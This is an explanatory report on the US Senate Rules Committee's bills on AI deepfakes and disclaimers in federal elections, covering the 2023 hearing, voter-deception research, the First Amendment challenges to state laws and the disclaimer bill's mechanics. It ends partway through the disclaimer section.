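# The US Senate Rules Committee's bills on AI in elections, from the 2023 hearing to 2026

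## The committee and its September 2023 hearing on AI and elections

The US Senate Committee on Rules and Administration (the Rules Committee) handles federal election and campaign finance law. In May 2024 it approved three bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in elections. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (the ban bill) would prohibit deceptive AI-made media of candidates for federal office. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (the disclaimer bill) would require a notice on political ads made with AI, and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (the guidance bill) would give election offices federal advice on AI. None of them became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and senators reintroduced at least two later that year. Much of the argument over them concerns deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a person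 saying or doing something they did not.

The ban and disclaimer bills would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), which limits campaign contributions and requires campaigns to disclose what they raise and spend and to identify themselves in their ads. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces FECA. No party may hold more than three of its six seats. Most decisions take four votes, so a party-line split blocks them. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002, certifies voting equipment, distributes grants and advises the state and local offices that run American elections. It has no enforcement power over campaigns.

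A Senate bill normally goes first to the committee that covers its subject. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, it can go to the full Senate, where the majority leader largely controls which bills are considered. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent if no senator objects. Otherwise, supporters generally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it, all within a two-year Congress, or the sponsors have to start again.

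In 2023 Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the committee, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska was its ranking, or most senior, Republican. Both party leaders, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, were members.

### The hearing of 27 September 2023

Klobuchar opened the hearing with a three-part plan (Senate Rules Committee, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, official transcript, 2023). She wanted Congress to ban the worst fakes, require labels on other ads that use AI, and spell out the FEC's power to act against deceptive ads. She and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just introduced the bill containing the ban, and she hoped to move some of the legislation by the end of the year. Fischer was more guarded, warning that rules "rushed into law" could stifle innovation and conflict with the First Amendment.

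One recent example was a video in which a fake Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Republicans should not be able to vote. Nearly 200,000 Twitter users had watched it within a week. In another, a presidential campaign had run an ad with AI-made images of its rival Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. In the third, Klobuchar asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address that does not exist. Unlike the other two, the third example involved no attempt to deceive, and neither a ban on faked candidates nor a label on ads would have prevented it.

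Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state and chief election official, described AI as amplifying old threats. He recalled a paper leaflet from about twenty years earlier that told residents of one neighborhood that people with surnames from A to L would vote on Tuesday and everybody else on Wednesday. A convincing email or deepfake could now spread the same lie. Simon also raised the "liar's dividend", which means that once people know deepfakes exist, they can dismiss a true recording as fake. Warnings about AI can therefore add to the problem. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* credits the term to the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron.

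Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, focused on the communities targeted by disinformation. Russian operatives had targeted Black Americans above all in 2016, and others had since targeted Spanish speakers and Asian communities. Wiley did not trust the platforms to deal with the problem, and in *Statement of Maya Wiley* (Wiley, 2023) she pointed out that YouTube had one person left in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. She also cited Elon Musk's figure of about 1,500 remaining employees at X, formerly Twitter, some 80 percent fewer than before he bought the company. Meta had cut 21,000 jobs, including some on the teams that police content.

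Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC who then led the Campaign Legal Center, made the legal case for acting. He suggested three steps similar to Klobuchar's: give the FEC more power to act against fraud, outlaw the use of AI to defraud voters, and extend disclosure rules to AI content. FECA's existing rule against fraud is narrow. It forbids federal candidates and their agents to misrepresent themselves as speaking for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate, but the only other people it covers are those who raise money under a false name. Potter (2023), in *Statement of Trevor Potter*, noted that the FEC had asked Congress every year since 2004 to extend the rule to all persons and to drop the requirement that the misrepresentation cause damage.

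Potter argued that the First Amendment protects a candidate who says that an opponent opposes abortion rights, even if the candidate is wrong or lying, because the statement is still the candidate's own account of the opponent. But he thought the courts would find no right to fabricate the opponent's voice, which he called "falsifying the speaker".

Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity and a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that any law could isolate the AI part of an ad. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (Chilson, 2023) describes how a hypothetical ad is made. The account manager drafts the script with ChatGPT, the camera detects faces and corrects lens distortion, editing software removes traffic noise and power lines, and another program redubs the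 actors in Hindi and moves their lips to match. Chilson argued that a cautious lawyer could not certify that such an ad contained no AI-generated content, so a broad disclosure law would lead to labels on every ad without informing viewers.

Chilson's second argument was that people who spread falsehoods already have Photoshop and selective editing but lack an audience, which a cheaper way to make content would not give them. This argument is reasonable for an anonymous prankster but weaker for a campaign or a well-funded outside group, which has already budgeted for airtime.

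Ari Cohn, free speech counsel at the think tank TechFreedom, objected to such restrictions under strict scrutiny, the constitutional test that requires a speech restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He questioned whether a restriction was necessary, since he saw no evidence that AI posed a unique threat and deepfakes seemed to have played little part in 2020. He argued that an AI-only law would not be narrow, because it would miss deceptive editing done by hand and catch AI-made material that conveys something true. As milder alternatives, he said the government could teach digital literacy and candidates could answer fakes with the facts.

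Cohn conceded that the government's interest is strongest against lies about the mechanics of voting, such as where to vote or how to register. But the ban bill deals with depictions of candidates, so an AI-generated version of Simon's leaflet would fall outside it unless the false instructions came from a faked depiction of a candidate.

### What the nods meant

After the opening statements, Klobuchar asked the panelists whether they saw at least a risk that people would use AI to deceive voters and undermine elections, and whether Congress should work to put guardrails in place. All five nodded both times, and at the end of the hearing Klobuchar cited their agreement as a reason to act.

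The witnesses' agreement covered very little. Klobuchar had asked only about "a risk", and said when asking the second question that the witnesses differed on how to proceed. Potter took a guardrail to mean a prohibition backed by penalties. Cohn had just proposed literacy programs, and Chilson wanted a central body of technical experts to advise federal agencies, along with rules that apply regardless of the tool used to deceive. Accepting "guardrails" was also compatible with criticizing the ban bill, which Chilson's written testimony called "an incumbent protection act" because it would restrict cheap production tools but not expensive hand-editing.

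During questioning, Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the Biden campaign might break such a law by using AI software to make Joe Biden look younger in photographs. Chilson answered "potentially" and asked why software should count when makeup and lighting did not. Klobuchar replied that the bill covered only materially deceptive content, not cosmetic changes. Simon thought courts could apply that materiality test, as they do in other fields. Cohn was unconvinced, because what is material to one voter may not be to another.

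Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, started with the easiest case and asked whether it would be protected speech for a rival to knowingly produce a realistic video of Senator Fischer making statements she never made, in order to mislead the public. Cohn answered that fraud normally requires proof that someone relied on the lie and suffered damage, then gave two examples that involved no AI. In 2012 Mitt Romney's campaign cut a Barack Obama speech so that Obama seemed to belittle business owners, and in 2020 critics accused Biden's campaign of dropping about 19 sentences from a Trump speech so that Trump seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. Pressed again, Cohn agreed with Ossoff in principle but did not know how to write a statute that would survive strict scrutiny.

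Potter replied that Obama and Trump had really spoken the words in the examples, however unfairly their opponents edited them, whereas a deepfake supplies words that nobody spoke. That distinction is real, but it does not show that deepfakes mislead more people. Chilson added that an AI video showing a senator in a place the senator never visited might be flattering and harmless, and that a ban would struggle to catch damaging fakes without also catching that one.

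The exchange seems to have influenced Klobuchar's view, at least on labels. She told Cohn that disclaimers would become meaningless if every ad had one, and said the most eye-opening part of the hearing was the question of what they should cover.

### Do deepfakes sway voters?

Three pieces of research came up at the hearing, and the speakers described none of them quite accurately.

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, told Cohn that in a 2020 study 85 percent of people who saw deepfakes found them credible. Merkley named neither the study's author nor its title, so the figure is weak evidence. *Deepfakes are here*, published by Good Authority, describes an experiment from the period that suggests otherwise. Participants watched versions of a well-known video in which a fake Obama insults Trump. Those who saw deceptively cut versions were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than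 those who saw the full version, which reveals that the video is fake, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

Wiley cited a RAND study in which, she said, roughly a third to a half of more than 2,500 people took a deepfake to be accurate. Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) published the study as *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*. They showed 3,035 adults, teachers, principals and students four short clips each of people talking about climate change. Some clips were real, and in others AI made the speaker argue the reverse of their actual view. Depending on the group, 27 to 50 percent of answers did not correctly identify whether a clip was real or fake. That range includes answers that took a real clip for a fake and answers of "cannot tell", as well as answers that took a fake for real. An earlier summary by the Challenger Center (2022), a partner in the research,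 gave 33 to 50 percent, which is probably where Wiley's range came from.

The adults got 46 percent of the deepfakes right, 11 percentage points below their score on real clips, while university students did better on the fakes than on the real clips. Wiley also said that seeing a deepfake repeatedly deepens belief in it. Doss and colleagues, however, showed people a series of different clips, and found that teachers, principals and students judged the third and fourth less accurately than the first. They found no such effect among adults in general.

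Cohn's study was the strongest of the three, and the most relevant, since it dealt with politics. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to invent a scandal about Elizabeth Warren. In the fall of 2020 they placed it in a mock Facebook feed for a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. Some saw the scandal as a deepfake video, while others heard it as audio or read it as text. The video deceived 42 percent, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to a Washington University in St. Louis summary, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the 2021 draft, the version available to Cohn, the figures were 47, 48 and 43 percent, according to Nieman Lab.

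This supports Cohn's claim that deepfakes are not uniquely credible. It also suggests that they can do harm, because more than four in ten people believed in a scandal that never happened. In the draft, the video also lowered Warren's rating by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no exposure. So Merkley and Cohn could both have been right. The result weakens the case for singling out AI in a statute much more than it weakens the idea that fabricated scandals do damage.

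Cohn's further claim that digital literacy and political knowledge "uniformly" improved people's judgment is too strong. In the Warren experiment, politically knowledgeable people were no better than others at spotting the fake. They did better only in a second task, which asked people outright to sort real clips from false ones. That task also produced the best evidence for Simon's worry about the liar's dividend, because people were more likely to reject real video that made their own side look bad. Half of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats believed that genuine footage of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was authentic.

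These survey experiments measured what people believed minutes after watching, not how they later voted. The fakes of 2020 were also cruder than today's. In a later experiment at Utah Valley University, viewers rated deepfake speakers at least as credible as real ones, and the participants most confident in their own judgment were three times as likely to be wrong, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

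### AI fakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Many experts had expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), but there was less AI misinformation than they had expected. In January, about 20,000 New Hampshire residents received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary, and Musk later shared an ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who examined 78 political deepfakes, concluded that alarm about AI election misinformation was overdone and that "cheap fakes", manipulated media made without AI, were far more common. On the evidence of that one election, Chilson and Cohn were closer to right about the near future than Schumer, who had warned the hearing that no election would be unaffected.

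The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm campaign, with more than $137 million spent on them. Its figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online. The project considers the 2026 total almost certainly too low because AI use is hard to detect. That difficulty must affect the 2024 figure too, but the gap is still enormous. According to Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026), Republican campaigns made the vast majority of the ads, which put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. These advertisers had money for distribution, so the bottleneck Chilson described did not hold them back.

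The spending totals, which date from October, refute the argument that campaigns hardly use AI. They do not show how many viewers were deceived or how many votes changed, and some viewers will have taken an invented scene for an obvious cartoon.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own output.

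Written falsehoods may be the larger danger. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes a review of 24 randomized trials, with more than 33,000 participants, which concluded that AI-written text was a more immediate and persuasive risk than AI images. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. The ban bill covers audio and visual media, so it would not apply to such an operation.

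The liar's dividend had also become a mainstream worry by then. Josephine Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) discussed a deepfake involving the Texas politicians Ken Paxton and James Talarico and reported experts' fear that voters would begin to doubt real footage. In 2025 a fake video went viral that showed Klobuchar using vulgar language about an ad featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*. Klobuchar wrote about it in *The New York Times* and again called for a ban on deepfakes of political candidates.

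## The ban on deceptive AI media of candidates and the free speech dispute

The ban bill would add a section to FECA, and most of the argument about it is over a few phrases. Klobuchar introduced it in September 2023 with two Republicans, Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine, and two fellow Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Michael Bennet of Colorado. In May 2024 the committee adopted a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) contains both the original text and the substitute.

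### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would protect candidates for federal office from images, audio and video that meet two conditions. First, AI that uses machine learning must have altered existing material or generated new material, and the result must appear authentic. Second, a reasonable person who considers the item's quality and the channel where it appears must either get a "fundamentally different" impression from the one the unaltered original would give, or believe that the item accurately shows something a person never said or did. The second alternative suits fabrications, which have no original to compare.

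The ban applies to anyone who "knowingly distributes" materially deceptive media of a candidate to influence an election or solicit funds. It also covers media distributed in a "federal election activity", which here means a public communication that promotes or attacks an identified federal candidate. An ad with a faked endorsement from a film star could therefore violate the ban, although the star could not sue.

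The bill does not define "materially", the word Klobuchar relied on when Hagerty asked about retouched photographs of Biden. A false belief about "any appearance" satisfies the reasonable-person test, and a retouched photograph or Chilson's flattering video of a senator could easily create one. Only "materially" would exclude these harmless cases, and judges would have to decide what it means.

The bill also sets no time window. The heading of its main section refers to distribution "prior to election", but the ban would apply from the day a person became a candidate. It would also cover unpaid speech. A person who forwards a fake to friends would be covered, as would a campaign that buys airtime, provided the person acts knowingly and for one of the two purposes. "Knowingly" probably means knowing that the media is fake, though the text could be clearer.

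The ban has three exemptions. Broadcasters and streaming services may show a fake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question. Newspapers, magazines and online publications that regularly carry news may publish one if they state that it does not accurately represent the candidate. Satire and parody are exempt without any notice, but the bill defines neither. A station that airs a fake in a paid ad is not exempt, and to avoid liability it would have to argue that its purpose was to sell airtime.

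A candidate who appears in deceptive AI media, or is its subject, could sue the distributor for an injunction, damages or both. Courts would have to give injunction requests precedence over other business, and could award attorney's fees to the winning side. The candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil suits. Because the ban would be part of FECA, the FEC could presumably enforce it too, but the bill gives the agency no specific role.

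### How the text changed

The 2023 version covered products of "artificial intelligence or machine learning". The substitute covers AI technology that uses machine learning, including deep learning, "natural learning processing" (apparently a mistake for natural language processing) and any technique of "similar or greater complexity". The new wording seems meant to exclude simple editing software, but the last phrase leaves unclear which software is covered.

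The substitute also changed the ban's wording from "with the intent to" influence an election to "for the purpose of" influencing one. The practical difference may be small, but the new phrase matches FECA's definitions of contributions and expenditures. In 1976 the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly when applying FECA's disclosure rules to independent speakers. A court might use that reading to limit the ban, though nothing in the bill requires it to.

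The most important change was the removal of a clause in the 2023 text that would have made any violation defamation per se, even if the fake was flattering. Courts presume that a statement in this category damaged the plaintiff's reputation. Without the clause, a candidate who sues for defamation has to prove it in the ordinary way.

The same five senators reintroduced the bill in March 2025 as S. 1213. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) keeps the substitute's operative text, including the slip.

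### The Kamala Harris parody

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad on YouTube. In it, an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody and added a notice that its sounds or visuals were digitally generated or heavily edited. Elon Musk shared it on X without the label or the notice. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a ruling on Minnesota's deepfake law, that X users reposted the video more than 240,000 times and that a governor and a US senator were among those who found it realistic.

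Klobuchar told the Senate five days later that the video was a parody and so "wouldn't fall under the deepfake ban", but she thought it should carry a disclaimer. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she warned that people who heard only a few sentences might believe Harris had said them.

Most elements of the ban are easy to establish here. Harris was a federal candidate, AI produced the voice, and Kohls knew it was fake. The video imitated a campaign ad and attacked a candidate about 100 days before the election, so a court would probably find that Kohls meant to influence the election. He might reply that he wanted laughs and advertising revenue, but he could have wanted those and still have meant to influence the election.

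The reasonable-person test is harder to apply because the answer may differ from copy to copy. Viewers could see the label on Kohls's YouTube page, but viewers of Musk's post had only the absurdity of the script to judge by. Colloton applied a similar test from the Minnesota law and concluded that the law did not cover Kohls's labeled videos, while a reasonable person could believe the unlabeled copy. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the title and not in the video itself. This matters because a title is easily lost when somebody reposts a clip.

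The federal exemption avoids this problem because it covers media that "constitutes satire or parody", with or without a label. As Klobuchar reads it, the exemption would protect Musk's post as well as Kohls's, even if Musk's post fooled people.

If a court instead declined to treat the video as parody, perhaps by holding that a parody must be recognizable as one, Harris could sue Musk for an injunction and damages. She could also sue anyone else who reposted the video without its parody label to influence the election, knowing that the voice was fake. Kohls would still have a good defense for his own upload, because its label makes a reasonable person less likely to believe it. The bill's text does not rule out this narrower view of parody, so Klobuchar's assurance would not settle the matter.

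### False speech and the First Amendment

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The ban bill is content-based because a court would have to look at what a video shows to know whether the ban applies. Courts presume that such laws are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They readily accept fair elections as a compelling interest, but most laws fail the tailoring requirement because the government cannot prove that less restrictive measures would not work.

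Some kinds of speech, including fraud and defamation, have traditionally fallen outside this protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether lies in general did too. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, a crime under the Stolen Valor Act. The Court struck down the act. Four justices rejected any general exception for false statements, while two others agreed with the result but preferred a more flexible test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits.

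Fraud normally requires reliance and damage, as Cohn told Ossoff. The ban bill requires no proof that any viewer believed the fake, changed a vote or thought less of the candidate, so its supporters cannot simply call the media it covers fraud or defamation. Impersonation is a better analogy for them, and is what Potter meant by "falsifying the speaker". The government can punish people who pose as federal officials, and the justices in *Alvarez* did not question that. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which made this comparison in support of a California deepfake law, conceded that the California law was broader than the impersonation statutes.

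A more recent decision makes the bill harder to defend. In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (Stras, 2026) on a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements intended to stop people from voting. An advocacy group wanted to argue that felons on supervised release could not vote, although Minnesota law allowed them to. The case did not involve a deepfake. The court held that the law against false statements probably violated the First Amendment. It found no historical exception for lies about voting, and noted that Minnesota could contact the people affected and tell them their rights.

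Minnesota therefore lost in an area where even Cohn had thought the government's interest was strongest. The case is an imperfect comparison because the group had a real legal argument based on the state constitution, whereas nobody can argue in good faith that a fabricated speech took place. Stras also objected that officials needed only a "reasonable basis" for expecting a violation to obtain an order silencing a speaker. The ban bill requires clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, but a preliminary injunction shortly before an election could still silence someone who the court later found had acted lawfully.

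### What the states have done

At the May 2024 markup, Klobuchar counted 14 states with laws on AI in elections, and by the end of July she counted 18. Two years later, Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen put the number at about 30, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

These totals include both bans and labeling requirements. Klobuchar told the Senate that Minnesota and Texas banned deepfakes of candidates and that most of the other laws involved disclaimers, according to the Congressional Record (2024). She listed Florida, Idaho, Indiana, New York, Oregon, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin as requiring disclaimers on AI-generated ads. Some laws combine the two approaches. Hawaii, for example, made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media without a suitable disclaimer. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign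 ad law*, described Montana's law as a prohibition, while Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, described it as a disclosure requirement. The growing number of laws is good evidence that state legislators of both parties want rules, but it is weaker evidence of support for an outright ban and little evidence of whether a ban is constitutional.

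### The rulings on state laws

California, Hawaii and Montana have all lost First Amendment cases over their own laws on deceptive election media. California's law, AB 2839, covered digitally created or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a challenge that the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest but found the law far too broad. The law exempted parody only if the creator added a prominent notice, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke". It also allowed any recipient of a fake to sue, and it penalized content that hurt candidates but not content that flattered them.

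Mendez also found the law too vague. California's lawyers had argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, but at a later hearing they took no position on whether the law covered it. The order protects only the named plaintiffs.

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked Hawaii's law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, as Calvert (2026) reported in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*. Park objected that the law had no parody exception and punished people for creating only a "risk" of harm. The law also let organizations representing voters sue over deception that was only likely. She found that Hawaii had not shown why fact-checking, public education and its existing election fraud and defamation laws were inadequate.

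In the Montana case, a political committee had sent flyers with photographs of state candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator. Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction in September 2026. She found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her order, too, protects only the plaintiffs, so the state can still enforce the law against everyone else.

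A second California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. Mendez struck it down in August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. This time the reason was Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state law, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. California appealed in September 2025. Cohn, by then at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), supported the challengers in FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

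Minnesota's law has so far survived on procedural grounds. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent within 90 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit held in February 2026 that Kohls lacked standing (the right to bring a case) because his labeled videos did not violate the law. State representative Mary Franson had standing because she had shared Musk's unlabeled post. But she had waited sixteen months to seek an injunction against the law, which she had voted for, and the court denied her emergency relief because of the delay. Judge Colloton expressly left the constitutional question open.

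The trial judge in that case threw out the state's expert declaration on the dangers of deepfakes because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

X challenged the same law in a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the court paused the company's constitutional claims and let its Section 230 claim proceed. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December the judge denied X an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that users could face charges under the law but the platform could not. Neither Minnesota case is therefore a precedent in favor of deepfake bans.

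### Would the ban bill survive?

The federal bill avoids several of the faults that the California and Hawaii judges identified.

| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Ban bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any digital creation or alteration | AI or other digital technology | AI that uses machine learning |
| Harm | Reasonably likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the election | Reckless disregard of a risk to a candidate or of changing votes | No harm required |
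| Private lawsuits | Any recipient | Depicted people, candidates, voters' organizations | Candidates who appear in the media or are its subject |
| Parody | Allowed with a notice | No exception, but a disclaimer removes liability | Exempt without a notice |
| Criminal penalties | None at issue in the ruling | Yes | None in the bill's text |

Klobuchar told the Senate that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill to be "narrowly tailored", and the comparison gives her some support. Mendez suggested that California could limit lawsuits to candidates whom false speech had actually harmed. The ban bill limits who can sue but does not require harm. This avoids the vague predictions about "electoral prospects" that troubled Mendez, and the bill's text treats flattering and damaging fakes alike. But omitting harm also makes the bill less like fraud and defamation law, where harm justifies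 the restriction. Park also noted that no candidate will sue over a fake that helps them. If the FEC did not enforce the federal ban, lawsuits under it would likewise target critical speech.

The bill covers only AI media, so it restricts less speech than the California and Hawaii laws, but it omits hand-edited fakes. Cohn and Chilson criticized this gap in 2023, and courts treat such gaps as evidence that a law is poorly tailored. Fischer made the opposite complaint in the Senate, that the bill was too broad.

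Section 230 would not override the ban, because the ban would also be federal law. But it would probably still protect platforms from civil suits over their users' posts, since the bill does not amend it. Klobuchar said that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which endorsed the bill, wanted to be able to cite "a law that says we have to take it down". The bill does not require this, although a candidate could use an injunction against the person who posted the fake to press a platform to remove it.

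Supporters' best argument may be that the alternatives to a ban are inadequate. Experts for California and Hawaii testified that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. Judge Mendez pointed to fact-checking tools on X, including its chatbot Grok, and Judge Park to media literacy. The Brennan Center's chatbot tests and the Warren experiment suggest that both remedies are less promising than the judges assumed. A better factual record might persuade another court, but the government would bear the burden of proof and have to explain why defamation law was not enough.

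If Congress passed the bill as written, a court that followed the California and Hawaii rulings would probably block it, at least for unpaid posts by ordinary people. The sponsors could improve its chances in court by limiting it to paid ads and requiring proof of harm to the candidate. The narrower bill would still cover a campaign that buys airtime for a fabricated confession, but it would leave out many of the reposts that spread the Harris video.

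## Disclaimers on AI-made political ads in the bills, at the agencies and on the platforms

Before proposing a ban, Klobuchar tried a labeling rule, which restricts speech less. In May 2023, four months before the hearing, she introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act with Bennet and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had introduced the same bill in the House two weeks earlier, shortly after the Republican National Committee released an ad built from AI images of an imagined second Biden term.

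The U.S. Senate's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) would have required a clear notice on federal political ads containing images or video that AI had generated "in whole or in part". It had no exception for small edits, so a campaign that used AI to fill in a patch of sky might have needed the same label as one that fabricated a speech. The bill set a format for notices in radio ads, but only AI-generated images or video triggered the requirement, so a cloned voice on the radio would not have needed a label. The bill never got past referral to the committee, and Alder noted in *Bipartisan bill would mandate disclosure of ‘substantial’ AI use in political ads* that only Democrats supported it.

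### How the disclaimer bill would work

In March 2024 Klobuchar introduced the disclaimer bill with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, who called it "pretty simple" (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads*, 2024). The bill exempts minor uses of AI but extends to AI audio and covers a wide range of ads.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) applies to almost every medium, including television, mailings, phone banks and the internet. It covers ads that expressly support or oppose a federal candidate and ads that ask for campaign money. It also covers any ad that refers to a candidate, including by showing their face or using their voice, between 120 days before the primary and the day of the general election. In Texas, which held its 2026 primary on 3 March, that period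 would have lasted exactly a year. A farm group that urged Texans to call a senator who was up for re-election would have needed a disclaimer throughout that year if its ad contained an AI-made image of a tractor. FECA's existing window for ads that only mention a candidate is 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, and it applies only to broadcast, cable and satellite.

A covered ad needs the label if it contains an image, audio or video that is "substantially generated" by AI, meaning created or materially altered with generative AI. The requirement does not cover text, so an actor can read out a script written by ChatGPT without a label. Alterations are exempt only if they are minor, such as color editing or cropping, and do not give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of the media.

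Most of the hypothetical ad that Chilson described at the hearing would qualify for the exception, because lens correction and noise removal are minor and don't mislead viewers. The Hindi version would probably need a label, because new voices and reshaped lips are more than a minor alteration, even if a faithful translation leaves viewers with the same understanding. Using AI to delete the word "not" from a candidate's sentence would not qualify either, however small the edit, because it would change what viewers understand.

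The bill offers safe harbors, which are formats that automatically count as clear and conspicuous. In a video with sound, a written notice must stay on screen throughout, and a spoken one must last at least four seconds at the beginning or end. Four seconds is about 13 percent of a 30-second ad and 27 percent of a 15-second one. A six-second online ad would have two seconds left for its message. The spoken notice must say that the sponsor "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication", which is misleading if AI produced only one image. Sponsors could word the notice differently, but they would lose the safe harbor.

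The FEC could fine a sponsor up to $50,000 per ad, depending on past violations and how widely the ad ran. It would use the simplified procedure it already has for late campaign finance reports, and failing to answer a complaint in time would count as admitting the alleged facts. Advertisers spent an average of about $620,000 per AI-made ad, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's 2026 totals, so the maximum fine would add roughly 8 percent to the cost, which some campaigns would surely pay to keep the label off.

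| | REAL Political Advertisements Act | Disclaimer bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI media that require a label | Images and video | Images, audio and video |
| Small edits | No exception | Exempt if minor and not misleading |
| Written notice in a video (safe harbor) | At least 4 seconds | Throughout |
| Spoken notice in a video (safe harbor) | At least 3 seconds | At least 4 seconds |
| Special penalty | None | Up to $50,000 per ad |
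| FEC deadline for rules | 120 days | 90 days |

The bill also shortens the wait before a complainant can take the FEC to court for failing to act, from 120 days to 45. That may still be too slow for the complainant to sue the advertiser directly before an election, because FECA first gives the agency 30 days to comply with a court ruling. If somebody had complained on 1 September 2026, the 45 days would have ended on 16 October. Even if a judge had ruled that day, the complainant could not have sued the advertiser until 15 November, twelve days after the election.

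### The payment requirement and the Harris parody

According to the Congressional Record, Klobuchar told the Senate in July 2024 that the disclaimer bill "would especially help in cases of parody", and she gave the Harris video that Musk had shared as an example. But the version she was asking the Senate to pass, the committee's substitute, would probably not have covered Musk's post.

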